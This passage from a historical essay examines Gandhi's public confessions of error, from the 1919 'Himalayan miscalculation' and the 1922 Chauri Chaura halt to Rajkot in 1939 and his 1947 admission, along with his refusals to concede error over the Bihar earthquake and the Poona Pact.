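Even the boy's note lacks one of these, repair, since the gold had gone to the creditor and Gandhi mentions no plan to replace it. His public confessions are also weakest on repair, and it is harder to say who had the right to receive them. The boy's father could forgive him because he had wronged his family, but nobody could forgive Gandhi on behalf of a dead policeman.

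### April 1919

The Rowlatt Act became law in March 1919, and Gandhi asked the country to answer it with a day of fasting, prayer and closed shops. He moved the day from 30 March to 6 April, but word of the change reached Delhi too late. The city went ahead on 30 March, and shootings followed there. In Bombay the day went well. Gandhi's *Autobiography* describes crowds bathing in the sea at Chowpatty and then walking in procession through the city, Hindus and Muslims together. That evening he and his volunteers sold two of his banned books, and one buyer gave fifty rupees for a copy priced at a quarter of a rupee. The government then decided that the reprints were a new edition, which it had never banned, so nobody had broken the law.

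The next morning Gandhi invited people to pledge themselves to Indian-made goods and to Hindu–Muslim unity. Only a handful came. He wrote that this neither pained nor surprised him, because people liked exciting work and disliked quiet constructive effort. He does not seem to have considered what such people would do if their excitement turned to anger.

On 8 April he left for Delhi and the Punjab. Police stopped him at Palwal the next day with an order to keep out, and he refused. He dictated a message hoping that nobody would resent his arrest and warning that violence against anyone, English or Indian, would damn the cause. The police took him back to Bombay and released him on 11 April. By then angry crowds were already out. In the Pydhuni district he found people throwing bricks at mounted police. He begged them to be calm but could not make himself heard, and the police charged with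 lances.

Gandhi went to the Police Commissioner, Griffith, to complain. Griffith told him that people would quickly take to disobeying laws, but the duty of keeping peaceful was beyond them. Gandhi answered that the people were peaceful by nature. Griffith asked what he would do if he became convinced that his teaching had been lost on them, and Gandhi said he would suspend civil disobedience. He had therefore named in advance the evidence that would make him halt a campaign, though he hardly ever named evidence that would make him give up nonviolence itself.

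That evening Gandhi told a crowd on the beach that if anyone outside the movement came to harm, every satyagrahi would be responsible, and his own responsibility would be "a million times heavier". He spoke of offering satyagraha against his own side by fasting. Desai copied the speech into his diary.

Worse news came from Ahmedabad, where he had his ashram. A rumour had spread that the police had also arrested Anasuya Sarabhai, a labour organiser whom the mill workers loved. The workers rioted and killed a sergeant. In Viramgam, a town in the same region, rioters murdered a government officer, and near Nadiad somebody tried to pull up the railway line. When Gandhi reached Ahmedabad on 13 April, the city was under martial law.

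On the same day, in Amritsar in the Punjab, troops under General Reginald Dyer fired on an unarmed crowd in a walled garden, the Jallianwala Bagh. The official count was 379 dead, and Indian estimates were much higher. Censorship kept the details from the rest of India for weeks, and Gandhi halted his campaign because of the crowds' actions, not the soldiers'. In 1920 the government made its own admission, calling the shooting an error of judgement in which Dyer had used more force than necessary. Narhari Parikh, who edited Desai's diary, complains that Dyer had to resign but was not even rebuked. The government had named an error, though not very precisely, and had done little else on the list.

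About 2,000 people came to the ashram on 14 April to hear Gandhi's colleague Vallabhbhai Patel read out a speech by Gandhi. In it, Gandhi announced a three-day fast, asked everyone else to fast for a day, and urged the rioters to confess. He also asked the government to pardon them. Neither the rioters nor the government did as he asked. He then began to meet rioters in person. The police wanted the names of those who had confessed to him, but according to Parikh he refused, saying that he was a reformer and could not reform people by giving them up for punishment. On 18 April he suspended civil disobedience.

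Several prominent citizens had begged him to do this and were happy. Others were dismayed and said mass satyagraha would be impossible if he required peace everywhere before he began. Gandhi replied that people who want to lead a satyagraha ought to be able to keep their followers within "the limited non-violence expected of them". He still thought so when he wrote the Autobiography. His critics made the same objection in 1922, when he had far more to lose by stopping.

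### The Himalayan miscalculation

Gandhi recalled that he went to Nadiad almost immediately after the Ahmedabad meeting and first used the phrase "Himalayan miscalculation" there. The timing is probably wrong. *The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi* is arranged chronologically, and its volume for August 1918 to July 1919 runs to 540 pages. The editors' cross-references put the April suspension at page 243 and the "Himalayan miscalculation" at page 435. If the pages are spread evenly over the period, he used the phrase in late June or early July, ten weeks or more after the meeting. The Autobiography also dates his journey to Delhi and the meeting itself a day early, and he may have combined two visits to Nadiad. If the later date is right, he stopped the campaign within days of the riots but took much longer to tell the public how large he thought his mistake had been.

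In the chapter *A Himalayan Miscalculation*, Gandhi explains the mistake through the law on bicycle lamps. An honest man won't steal, whether or not there is a law against it. But he feels no remorse about cycling after dark without a lamp, and if he does light one, it is to avoid prosecution. A satyagrahi obeys even that kind of rule willingly, as a duty to society. Only a person who has obeyed in this way can judge which laws are just and has the right to break certain laws in well-defined circumstances. Gandhi's error was to call on people to break laws before they had earned that right.

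Gandhi admitted less than the name suggests. He said the people had rioted because nobody had trained them, and he still believed they were peaceful by nature, a belief Griffith had challenged. He didn't say that civil disobedience was wrong or that he had misjudged the Rowlatt Act.

It also fits the events in Ahmedabad poorly. The mill workers were reacting to a rumour that a woman they trusted was in jail, not breaking a law they had chosen as unjust before they were ready. A habit of willing obedience might have held them back, but so might a quick denial of the rumour. Gandhi had told Griffith that the Punjab government needlessly provoked people by turning him back, so he knew his own error was not the only cause, but he leaves the government out when he defines the miscalculation.

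Gandhi had a rule that encouraged this. A person should look at his own mistakes through a convex lens, which magnifies them, and at other people's through the opposite kind. Only then, he thought, would that person arrive at "a just relative estimate of the two". Most people see their own faults as smaller than they are and other people's as larger, and the two lenses are meant to correct for this.

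But Gandhi gives no way to tell how strong the lens should be, and it will further distort the view of a person who already blames himself too much. The rule is also better suited to settling a quarrel than to finding out why something went wrong. If an inquiry into a riot plays down the part of the police, it will reach a false conclusion and recommend the wrong remedy. Gandhi himself did not always play down the faults of others. Only days before the riots, in the letter to Charles Andrews about the Delhi shootings, he had called the government Satanic.

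The confession brought him "no small amount of ridicule", but he never regretted it. He also said that before restarting mass civil disobedience, he would need a band of well-tested volunteers who understood its conditions and could keep other people to them. He raised a corps in Bombay and put out leaflets on the meaning of satyagraha. Few people enlisted, those who did took no regular training, and new recruits dwindled. He concluded that the training would go more slowly than he had expected.

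### From Bombay to Chauri Chaura

Gandhi did not wait for it before starting a much larger campaign, non-cooperation, in August 1920. Indians were to give up government titles, schools, law courts and councils, and foreign cloth. The campaign drew on anger over the Punjab and on Muslim anger that the victors of the First World War were threatening the Khilafat, the Ottoman sultan's office as head of Islam. Gandhi told the Congress, the main nationalist organisation, that Indians could win swaraj, or self-rule, within a year if they carried out the whole programme. Parikh remarks that people rarely pay much attention to such conditions.

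Gandhi planned to begin mass civil disobedience in Bardoli, a rural district of Gujarat whose people he considered the most peaceful in India. On 17 November 1921, when the Prince of Wales landed in Bombay, crowds attacked people who had gone to welcome him. Gandhi saw some of the violence himself and called off the campaign before it started. Over the next weeks the government arrested nationalist leaders across the country, and Gandhi revived the plan. On 1 February 1922 he wrote to the Viceroy, Lord Reading, to give notice of it.

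Three days later a crowd killed the police at Chauri Chaura, in the Gorakhpur district of northern India. The preface to *The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi* (Gandhi, 1966) gives the date as 4 February and the number of dead policemen as 21, though other accounts give 22 or 23. According to Gandhi's informant, a procession had passed the police station on a promise that the police would leave it alone, but the constables abused some of the stragglers. The crowd turned back when the stragglers cried out for help. The constables fired until their ammunition ran out, then shut themselves in the station. The crowd set fire to it, hacked the men to pieces as they came out, and threw the bodies into the flames.

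Gandhi later wrote that as soon as he heard the news he decided to stop, and that he consulted his colleagues afterwards. On 8 February he told members of the Working Committee, the Congress executive, that he would not lead a movement that was half violent and half nonviolent, even if it led to "so-called swaraj". The workers in Bardoli, young and old, warned him that if he retreated after challenging the government, the whole country would be disgraced before the world. The Working Committee met in Bardoli on 11 and 12 February and suspended all civil disobedience indefinitely. Gandhi told the people of Bardoli to pay their land revenue at once.

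On the evening of Sunday 12 February he began a fast of five days, taking only water. He had wanted to fast for fourteen.

### "The Crime of Chauri Chaura"

Gandhi shared the confession outside the movement by telegraphing a message to the Associated Press. The Taranaki Daily News' *Indian Unrest* (1922) gave readers in New Zealand a summary on 16 February, the same day that *Young India* published the full article, "The Crime of Chauri Chaura".

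Gandhi opens the 1922 confession by saying that God has now warned him three times, first through the riots of 1919 and then through those of November 1921. He calls the third warning the bitterest humiliation because he had just written to the Viceroy in threatening terms. He writes that the voice of Satan told him it would be cowardly to withdraw the next day, and that he answered that it is far better to look untrue before the world than to be untrue to oneself. He compares confession to a broom that sweeps away dirt and leaves the floor cleaner, and says he feels stronger for having confessed.

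The error he admits to is worse than that of 1919, when he had failed to see the danger, because this time he saw it and went ahead. In the article he says that he did not heed the warning of riots in Madras. Three days later he was franker in a letter to Jawaharlal Nehru, a young Congress leader then in prison. "I drowned the warning voice," he wrote. Before the killings, Hindus and Muslims in several provinces had written to tell him that nationalist volunteers were becoming aggressive and getting out of hand. In one town volunteers had tried to seize the town hall by force, and in another they were keeping children out of a high school. In Gorakhpur the movement had enlisted 36,000 volunteers, of whom fewer than 100 kept to the pledge they had signed.

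Gandhi calls himself the "instrument, however involuntary" of the killings, and compares himself to a surgeon who has proved unskilful in a dangerous case and must either give up or learn to do better. He is harder on himself in "Divine Warning", published in Gujarati on 19 February. He writes that a man who errs once deserves pardon, and perhaps a man who errs twice, but a man who errs three times deserves only dismissal. He asks why he meddles in such affairs if he doesn't understand human nature, and answers that he cannot hold himself back. He would be happy for people to dismiss him or think him a fool, but he doesn't resign.

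So he chose his own penalty, one he knew he could bear, and by the third day he told Desai that he felt none the worse for it. Other people suffered more. In an interview on 15 February with *The Bombay Chronicle*, a nationalist newspaper, the questioner reminded him that at least 15,000 people had gone to jail expecting self-rule to come soon. Few of them can have had anything to do with the crime at Gorakhpur, but Gandhi replied that they had to suffer for it and that the Congress must for the time being "sacrifice the prisoners".

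Gandhi held that penance ought to be secret, but he made this fast public because it was also meant to punish the people of Chauri Chaura. Love, he wrote, punishes only by suffering. In the Gujarati article he added that if people ignored the warning, five days might become fifteen, then fifty, and he might die. A confession does not need such a warning. He was using people's fear for his life to hold them to nonviolence, and the mill owners of Ahmedabad had already found such a fast hard to refuse.

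To repair the harm, Gandhi asked the killers to hand themselves over to the government and confess, and he asked Congress workers to find them and persuade them to do so. The article does not mention the constables' families. In 1919 he had refused to give the police the names of men who confessed to him. He did not offer to name anyone in 1922 either, but his advice was now much more dangerous to follow. The courts eventually hanged 19 men for the killings.

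Gandhi was much more certain about the decision to halt. He allowed that it might be politically unwise but wrote that there was "no doubt that it is religiously sound". This partly supports the conviction reading. He could accuse himself of ignoring evidence, misjudging followers and failing as a leader without doubting that a movement that had killed helpless men had to stop.

### Can one riot stop a nation?

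Most Congress leaders thought Gandhi had blundered by stopping the campaign. Many of them heard the news in prison. Pattabhi Sitaramayya, who wrote the official history of the Congress, records that Motilal Nehru, Jawaharlal's father, and Lala Lajpat Rai, the Punjabi leader, sent Gandhi long, indignant letters. They asked why he should punish the whole country for the sins of one place, or a town at the foot of the Himalayas because a village at the southern tip of India had failed to stay nonviolent. Subhas Chandra Bose, then a young organiser in jail in Calcutta, later wrote in *The Indian Struggle* (1935) that ordering a retreat when public enthusiasm was close to boiling point was "a national calamity".

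Jawaharlal Nehru put the objection most carefully, in his 1936 autobiography. He deplored the killings, but he thought that if a crowd of excited peasants in a remote village could halt a national struggle, something must be missing from the method. Nobody could guarantee that such violence would not happen. He asked whether the leaders had to train more than 300 million people in nonviolence before they could act. Even if they managed it, the police could send in agents to start a riot, so the nonviolent method would always fail if it required perfect peace.

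As a rough calculation, suppose that a national movement covers 250 districts, each with a 1% chance of a serious political riot in any month, independently of the others. The chance of a month with no riot anywhere is 0.99^250, or about 8%, and the chance of three such months in a row is about 1 in 2,000. A leader who stops at the first riot will therefore almost certainly stop within three months, even if the great majority of his followers are peaceful. Training helps, but it would have to cut the monthly risk in each district to about 1 in 7,500 to give him a 90% chance of lasting three months.

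The interviewer from *The Bombay Chronicle* put much the same case to Gandhi, saying that any single "mad cap" could wreck the campaign and that Buddha and the other great teachers of love had not made India nonviolent in 2,500 years. Gandhi replied that he was attempting something much humbler than they had. He expected violence to continue, and stray cases would not disturb him. He had stopped because the violence near Gorakhpur came from a crowd with "a vague sense of political wrong", not from one person or a private quarrel. He described that crowd to Nehru as politically minded and in sympathy with non-cooperation.

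He also said he would not have stopped if Bardoli had been resisting over a grievance of its own. But Bardoli was to act in the name of India, so the rest of India had to be peaceful. He compared violence elsewhere to a grain of arsenic that spoils a whole pot of milk. He pointed to earlier campaigns that had stayed nonviolent, in South Africa and in the Kheda district in 1918, where the grievances were local or the numbers smaller. If national mass disobedience proved impossible, he said, he could devise milder forms.

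Gandhi's best argument was to ask who would have controlled the people behind the violence at Chauri Chaura if the Bardoli campaign had succeeded and the British had abdicated. A movement that cannot restrain its violent supporters while it is seeking power will have no peaceful way to restrain them once it governs. This reason for stopping doesn't depend on any belief about God or the purity of means, and none of the objections from prison really addresses it.

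The distinction between stray and political violence also answers the charge that a lone criminal could stop the movement, but not Nehru's point about police agents, who could have provoked a political crowd as easily as a private one. Gandhi then took back much of what he had conceded. In the same interview he said he would want "almost absolute assurances" before he next began mass disobedience, and in the article he required confidence that peace would hold even under government provocation, which no leader of a movement that size could have had.

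How much India lost by the halt depends on the state of the movement in February 1922. According to Parikh, the Governor of Bombay later said that it had come within an inch of success, though he was not the most reliable judge of a danger he had survived. Gandhi's figures for Gorakhpur suggest that the movement was already breaking down, and Nehru himself came round to this view. He wrote in his autobiography that Chauri Chaura was only the last straw, and that the movement was disintegrating despite its apparent strength, with most of its good organisers in jail. He thought Gandhi had probably been right to stop, though he disliked how Gandhi had done it. He also wondered whether the sudden halt had driven the suppressed violence into the Hindu–Muslim riots of the following years.

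If so, Gandhi might have answered his critics better by talking less about God's warning and more about the 36,000 volunteers. He gave Nehru the evidence in a private letter, but also told him that a prisoner was badly placed to judge and should ignore the outside world, study something serious and keep spinning. When the wider Congress committee met in Delhi on 24 and 25 February, Gandhi faced what he called a hurricane of opposition. He told the members that he was incorrigible, and that the only tyrant he accepted was the "still small voice within". They passed the resolutions almost unchanged. He wrote that he came away a sadder man and, he hoped, a wiser one. The government arrested him in March.

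### The next campaigns

Gandhi did not lead another national campaign of civil disobedience for eight years. In January 1930 he still seemed to hold to his old condition. Tendulkar's biography *Mahatma* quotes him saying in *Young India* that he could lead mass civil disobedience to success within a few months, "granted a perfectly non-violent atmosphere" and a completed programme of constructive work. By the end of February he had dropped the condition. He wrote in the same paper that his followers should do everything possible to restrain violence, but that civil disobedience, once begun this time, must not stop while a single resister remained free or alive.

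That was close to what the Nehrus had wanted in 1922. He also began more carefully, opening the campaign against the salt tax by marching to the sea with about eighty people from his ashram who had lived for years under its discipline. They were the band of trained volunteers he had called for in 1919 and failed to raise. In April revolutionaries in Bengal raided the armoury at Chittagong and killed several men. Gandhi condemned the violence and kept the campaign going.

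Gandhi learned two things from the two halts. He became better at choosing who should break the law first, and in 1940 he went further and picked individual resisters one at a time. He also stopped treating violence elsewhere as a sufficient reason to call off a campaign, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison of violence to arsenic in milk. If the rule of 1930 was right, he was probably wrong to insist in 1922 that Bardoli could not act until the rest of India was peaceful. He confessed to starting too early in 1919 and 1922, but he does not seem to have confessed to setting a condition that no national movement could meet.

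In 1942 Gandhi wrote that he had waited for the country to become nonviolent enough and could wait no longer, and that he would ask people to resist even at some risk. The government arrested him that August, before the campaign had properly begun, and crowds burned railway stations and killed officials. From detention he blamed the government for goading them. In 1922 he had accepted that the constables killed at Chauri Chaura had greatly provoked the crowd, but he had still counted their deaths as his own failure.

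## Later confessions, and errors Gandhi would not admit

Gandhi admitted errors in 1919 and 1922 after crowds on his own side had killed people, and again in 1939 after he had won a dispute in Rajkot, a small princely state in western India. He had gone to school there, and his father had been its chief minister. Princes governed such states under the supervision of a British official, the Resident.

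### Rajkot, 1939

Vallabhbhai Patel, by now one of the main Congress leaders, supported a campaign in Rajkot for a share in government. On 26 December 1938 the ruler, the Thakore Saheb, agreed to set up a committee of ten to draft reforms. In a private letter that day, he wrote that he would nominate seven members recommended by Patel. According to notes of a meeting two days later, published in Gandhi's paper *Harijan*, the Resident told the ruler that he had given up his cards and that Patel was the least trustworthy man in the Congress.

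In January the ruler rejected some of Patel's names because he wanted room for Muslims and for the Bhayats, landholders related to the ruling family. Patel would not agree, and on 21 January the ruler announced seven names of his own. The ruler said he was free to choose whether to accept Patel's recommendations, but Patel said they were binding.

Gandhi blamed the Resident for the breach and arrived in Rajkot on 27 February. UK Parliament's *Rajkot Situation*, which gives the British government's version, says that on 2 March he sent the ruler an ultimatum with a deadline of noon the next day. He began his fast on 3 March, aged 69. Within three days he could not sit up in bed without getting dizzy, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Fast by Gandhi*. He had also asked the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, to intervene. He ended the fast on 7 March, after accepting that the Chief Justice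 of India, Sir Maurice Gwyer, would decide what the ruler's letter meant. Gwyer ruled that Patel had full authority to choose the seven.

But Gandhi could not get the award carried out. The ruler's adviser, Durbar Virawala, delayed at every step. The Muslims and the Bhayats said that Gandhi had promised them seats and broken his word. That dispute was also to go to Gwyer. On 19 April Gandhi offered to let the ruler appoint his own committee, provided that the reformers could check its report against the award and refer any defects to Gwyer. Virawala refused because the award would still be a threat to him.

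On 17 May, Gandhi decided to give the award up. In "Confession and Repentance", he wrote that the fast had been "tainted with himsa" because he had asked the Viceroy to compel the ruler. He said he should have addressed the fast to the ruler alone, and been content to die if he could not melt the ruler's heart. He also admitted to playing a "double game" since the fast, by trying to win Virawala over while threatening him with the award. He apologised to the Viceroy, the Chief Justice, the Muslims, the Bhayats, the ruler and Virawala, about whom he had harboured evil thoughts.

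Of all his public confessions, this one is most like the note he gave his father as a boy. He named the fault exactly, addressed the people he had wronged and gave back what he had gained. But he did not apologise to the reformers or the 75,000 people of the state, who had stood to benefit from the award. He told his co-workers that he had saved them from the burden of his sin.

Gandhi's secretary, Mahadev Desai, argued with him before the statement went to the typist. Desai pointed out that Gandhi had also settled for arbitration at Ahmedabad in 1918. Gandhi replied that the mill owners had offered it themselves, whereas at Rajkot he had gone over the ruler's head. Desai then asked why he would not wait for Gwyer's second ruling, so that nobody could say he was afraid of it. Gandhi expected to win and saw that a renunciation after a second victory might look more impressive, but he said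 a right decision could not wait, and he felt "free as a bird".

Gandhi may have given up less than it seems by renouncing the award. He told his co-workers that they could hardly have had it enforced without him, and that he would have needed enormous labour and time to do it. So renouncing it also spared him a long legal fight. But if he had only wanted to avoid that fight, he could have blamed Virawala's obstruction, which would have been largely true and much less embarrassing.

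Auckland Star's *Inexplicable* (1939) carried a report from the Bombay correspondent of *The Times*, with the comment that Gandhi's action at Rajkot was one of the inexplicable ones by which he occasionally confounded friends and opponents alike. Manawatu Standard's *Fast a Mistake* (1939) ran the same report the next day. The fault at Rajkot lay in how he had won, which bothered almost no one but him, whereas in 1919 and 1922 people could see bodies and burnt buildings.

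### What the Rajkot confession left out

Gandhi blamed the appeal to the Viceroy, not the fast itself, and thought a fast addressed only to the ruler would have been pure. This is doubtful, because leaving out the Viceroy would have reduced the pressure on the ruler without removing it. A man whom millions revered was threatening to die in a minor prince's capital. Even if nobody had sent a telegram to Delhi, the prince would have had to think about riots and his own future.

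Tagore had raised a different objection in 1933, when Gandhi was about to begin another fast. It appears in *The Mahatma and The Poet*, a collection of the two men's letters and articles. Tagore shuddered at the thought of a "tremendous mistake never having the opportunity of being rectified". This is the fallibilist's argument against killing, applied to the risk of killing oneself. Gandhi's experience at Rajkot supports it. He found his error there because he lived to face ten weeks of difficulties afterwards, and he said that without them his eyes would not have been opened. If he had undertaken the purer fast and died, he could not have discovered anything wrong with it.

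Gandhi went on fasting, and in February 1943, while in detention, he announced a three-week fast. The government's communiqué, printed in *Gandhiji's Correspondence with the Government, 1942-44*, said that nothing could justify fasting for political ends and that Gandhi himself had admitted such fasting contained an element of coercion. His opponents could now quote his admission against him, a risk most politicians avoid by not making such admissions.

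### The admission of 1947

By the summer of 1947 Gandhi had a much larger error to explain. The British were leaving, the Congress had agreed to the partition of India, and Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs were killing one another in numbers far beyond anything in 1919 or 1922. Visitors kept asking him why he did not lead a fight against partition, which he had always opposed.

He answered some of them in New Delhi on 18 July, in a talk that *Harijan* published on 27 July. "I have admitted my mistake," he says in the version in Gandhi Ashram Sevagram's *My Non-violence*. He had thought that the Indian struggle was based on nonviolence, he said, but it had been passive resistance, a weapon of the weak, which leads naturally to armed resistance as soon as people have the chance. He recalled contradicting Hosken on this point in South Africa. He still thought he had been right about the Transvaal,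 but wrong to think that he had started the same thing in India.

One of the friends tried to help by saying that Gandhi had always described the Indian struggle as nonviolent, though it was the nonviolence of the weak. Gandhi, who had never known such dark despair, rejected this excuse. He said that the description had been mistaken too, because nonviolence and weakness were a contradiction in terms.

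He returned to the subject in August, the month of independence, when he met some students in Calcutta. An American professor, Stuart Nelson, had asked him why Indians who had won their freedom more or less peacefully could not stop a civil war the same way. *Non-violence and free India*, a report dated 20 August that *Harijan* published on the 31st, gives his reply. He said that Indians had harboured anger against the British while pretending to resist them nonviolently. Once the British were leaving, the hidden violence "recoiled upon us" and the communities turned on each other over the division of power. Many English friends had warned him that the movement was not truly nonviolent, and he said they had been right.

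In 1919 Gandhi had said that the people were not ready yet, but in 1947 he said that he had misunderstood the nature of the largest movement of his life. This also conceded a point to his critics, which he seldom did. He was making a factual claim about what millions of people had felt towards the British while they marched and went to jail, and he must have been partly right, since few people can have felt no anger towards a government that was beating them. But resentment of the British explains little about why neighbours in Bengal and the Punjab murdered each other. The terms of the partition, the speed of the British departure and decades of rivalry between the parties probably mattered more. As in 1919, he blamed a disaster with many causes mostly on a moral failing on his own side.

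Gandhi also played down his own share of the error. In July 1947 he put part of the blame on God, saying that he would not have launched the struggle if he had known the truth, but that God had wanted this work from him and so had "blurred his vision". In August he said that he had laboured under an illusion but was never sorry for it, because without it India would not have got so far. At Rajkot, by contrast, he had admitted his weakness and given up what he had gained.

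### The Bihar earthquake

On 15 January 1934 an earthquake in Bihar, in north-east India, killed more than 10,000 people, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Paranjape (2011) notes in *Natural Supernaturalism?* that Gandhi was then campaigning against untouchability in the south. In his first speech after the disaster, according to Scroll.in, he only set the earthquake and untouchability side by side as two calamities. In his next speech, at Tuticorin, he asked his audience to be superstitious enough to believe that the earthquake was "a divine chastisement" for the sin against people whom Hindus described as untouchable.

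Tagore could hardly believe the reports. On 28 January he sent Gandhi a protest and asked him to pass it to the press if they were accurate. Gandhi confirmed his view, and on 16 February *Harijan* printed the protest. Tagore made four main points:

- Physical disasters have purely physical causes.
- A God who taught good conduct by killing at random, children and untouchables included, would be morally worse than human beings.
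- Oppressive factories and prisons are still standing, so the weight of human cruelty evidently does not bring buildings down.
- Gandhi's opponents could use the same reasoning to blame the earthquake on him.

The effect on the public troubled him most, because Gandhi had freed his countrymen from fear and was now encouraging the unreason that kept them from freedom.

Gandhi replied in *Harijan* that he would listen to Tagore more readily than to any other critic, but that he had read Tagore's statement three times and still held to what he had written. He believed that not a leaf moves except by God's will, and that spiritual causes can have physical effects. He granted that he was utterly ignorant of how the laws of nature work, and that he could not prove the connection he felt "instinctively", any more than he could prove the existence of God to a sceptic. He argued that even if the belief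 proved unfounded, it would have done good by spurring people to purify themselves. In his view, it would be a degrading superstition only if he used it to castigate his opponents.

Kumar (2020), in *Gandhi, Kant and Superstition*, finds that Gandhi answered the first objection by proposing a different metaphysics, without arguing for it, and never answered the objections about random victims and factories. Kumar thinks Gandhi did not directly answer the fourth objection either. In fact, Gandhi conceded it when he wrote that orthodox Hindus had "a perfect right" to say that his preaching against untouchability had caused the earthquake. This was fair-minded, but it ruined his case, because a disaster that supports both sides equally well is not evidence for either.

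Kumar also finds partial support for Gandhi in Immanuel Kant, who thought human reason naturally connects misfortunes with wrongdoing, and allowed people to make that connection if it made them better. On Kumar's reading, both men distinguished faith from superstition by a belief's effect on the moral community. But Kumar notes that Kant did not claim to know that spirits move matter, whereas Gandhi thought sin could cause earthquakes.

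In 1921 Gandhi argued that people cannot know absolute Truth and so are not competent to punish. In 1934 he again stressed human ignorance, but this time to protect his belief about whom God had punished and why. He held that Tagore's objections could not count against this belief, because no scientist knew all the laws of God. Taking his own ignorance seriously should have made Gandhi less sure of the belief, but he remained just as sure and only made it harder to refute.

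Gandhi did behave well in the argument. He published Tagore's attack in his own paper and included himself among the sinners. The two men were still firm friends, although *Tagore and Gandhi* (1934), in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post, described them as a saint and a poet who had once been friends and whose quarrel was entertaining India. On 6 February Tagore had publicly defended Gandhi against slander, and in 1936 Gandhi found 60,000 rupees for Tagore's school.

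### The Poona Pact

The other refusal had larger political consequences. In 1932 the British planned to give the untouchables separate electorates, in which only untouchables would choose certain members of the legislatures. B. R. Ambedkar, their most prominent leader, wanted this protection. Gandhi thought separate electorates would divide Hindus forever, and in September he began a fast to the death in Yeravda prison. Within days Ambedkar signed the Poona Pact, giving up separate electorates in return for more reserved seats, which all Hindu voters would help to fill.

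The following year Tagore, who had approved of the pact, decided that it did a serious injustice to Bengal. Gandhi wrote to him on 27 July 1933 that he was "not at all convinced that there was any error made". He had discussed the complaint with people who ought to know and corresponded with those who made it. If Tagore could call the parties together and prove an injustice, Gandhi would "strain every nerve" to have it put right. This answer is much better than the one about the earthquake, because Gandhi said what would change his mind and how Tagore could show it.

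Ambedkar's more basic complaint, in *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), was that the fast was "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people". If Gandhi had died, caste Hindus might have taken revenge on untouchables in villages all over India, and Ambedkar had to negotiate with that in mind. Gandhi said that he was fasting to move the conscience of caste Hindus, and the pact did give the untouchables about twice as many seats. But at Rajkot he renounced a prince's concession because he had obtained it by coercion, and he never renounced the concession he obtained from the untouchables, some of the poorest people in India.

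### The record from 1919 to 1947

The costs below include those of the errors as well as those of confessing them.

| Case | What he admitted | Cost to him | Cost to others | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919, Rowlatt campaign | A misjudgement of the people's readiness | Ridicule; a three-day fast | Deaths in the riots; a halted campaign | He looked for trained volunteers, and used them in 1930 |
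| 1922, Chauri Chaura | A misjudgement of readiness, and ignoring warnings | His colleagues' anger; a five-day fast | The policemen's lives; thousands in jail for a campaign he had stopped; 19 hangings | No national civil disobedience for eight years |
| 1933, Poona Pact | No error, though he offered to reopen the question | Tagore's support for the pact | Separate electorates, which Ambedkar had wanted | Nothing |
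| 1934, earthquake | Ignorance of nature's laws, but no error | Tagore's public rebuke | Encouragement to superstition, in Tagore's view | Nothing |
| 1939, Rajkot | Impurity in the method | The award; some of his co-workers' confidence | The reformers' seven seats | He gave up the award but not fasting |
| 1947, the freedom struggle | A fact: it had been passive resistance | Despair; his belief about his main achievement | The communal killings, as he explained them | He called for the "non-violence of the brave" |

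Gandhi's admissions grew in scope, from misjudging a crowd in 1919 to misjudging a nation in 1947. He did not admit in any of these cases that the principle of satyagraha was wrong.

### Could anything have counted against satyagraha?

After Rajkot, Gandhi told his co-workers that if he had trusted entirely in God and his fast, the ruler and Virawala would have relented and come to him as friends. Otherwise he would have died, and "it would have been a worthy death". He thought either outcome would have been better than what he got. In Calcutta in 1947 he made much the same point about Jesus, who lost his life but, he said, had defeated Pilate.

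An event supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If surrender and death both count as success for satyagraha, neither can be evidence that it works. Gandhi would not have to explain his defeats, but he also could not cite his victories as evidence for the method.

The 1947 admission carries a similar danger, because it could let Gandhi avoid ever recording a failure of satyagraha. He could call a nonviolent campaign satyagraha if it ended well and only passive resistance if it ended in riots. He did have a standard that was partly independent of the outcome, which was whether the resisters felt ill will towards their opponents. An observer could have asked about this in 1930, and Gandhi's English friends apparently did, but he applied the standard strictly only after the killing had started.

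Gandhi made at least one prediction that can be checked against later events, and the result is mixed. In July 1947 he said that failing to turn the country to nonviolence would mean goodbye to freedom, and might even mean military dictatorship. Pakistan came under military rule in 1958. India built a large army and fought several wars, but kept elected governments except for nearly two years of emergency rule in the 1970s under a civilian prime minister.

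George Orwell pressed the question hardest in "Reflections on Gandhi" (1949). He doubted that Gandhi's methods could work where opponents of the regime disappear in the night and are never heard of again, because resisters need a free press and the right of assembly to appeal to anyone. He also cited Louis Fischer's report that Gandhi thought the German Jews should have committed collective suicide to rouse the world against Hitler. After the war Gandhi defended this view by saying that they had been killed anyway and might as well have died significantly. If the murder of millions did not make him doubt that suffering reaches the conscience of an oppressor or of the world, it is hard to think of an event that would have.

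Satyagraha combines a moral claim, that killing is wrong, with a practical one, that nonviolence converts opponents and masses of people can practise it. Riots and massacres can refute only the practical claim, since a person may believe that killing is wrong without expecting to win by refusing to kill. On the practical claim, Gandhi did give some ground. About five months before his death, he told the Calcutta students that nobody had yet perfected the method for large masses, that India's satyagraha was "a very imperfect experiment", and that in the quarrel between Hindus and Muslims it had "proved a failure on the whole". He still concluded that free India had a duty to perfect the method. A scientist may also keep a theory after a failed experiment, if there is a better experiment to try.

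### Correction, purification or authority

Gandhi's confessions may have corrected his errors, purified him in his own eyes, or strengthened his hold over his followers. One confession could do all three, but the evidence for each would differ. If the confessions corrected his errors, his later conduct should have changed in ways that addressed the causes of those errors. If they purified him, he need only have felt clean again. If they mainly served his authority, he should have kept as much power as before and tended to confess the errors that least harmed it.

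The best evidence that Gandhi corrected the errors he confessed comes from 1919, though the correction was slow. He called for trained volunteers then but did not have them to use until 1930. Rajkot also offers some evidence of correction. When Virawala said that the award was still hanging over him, Gandhi saw the force of the objection and acted on it within a month. But he did not change his mind about fasting, which his critics thought was the real fault.

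C. Sankaran Nair did not believe that Gandhi corrected himself at all. Nair, a former president of the Congress, also opposed official violence, and had resigned from the Viceroy's council in 1919 in protest at martial law in the Punjab. In *Gandhi and Anarchy*, Nair (1922) says of Gandhi that "Facts must submit to the dictates of his theories." He was referring to Gandhi's views on machinery, schools and the new legislatures, but Gandhi's later response to the earthquake is a better example.

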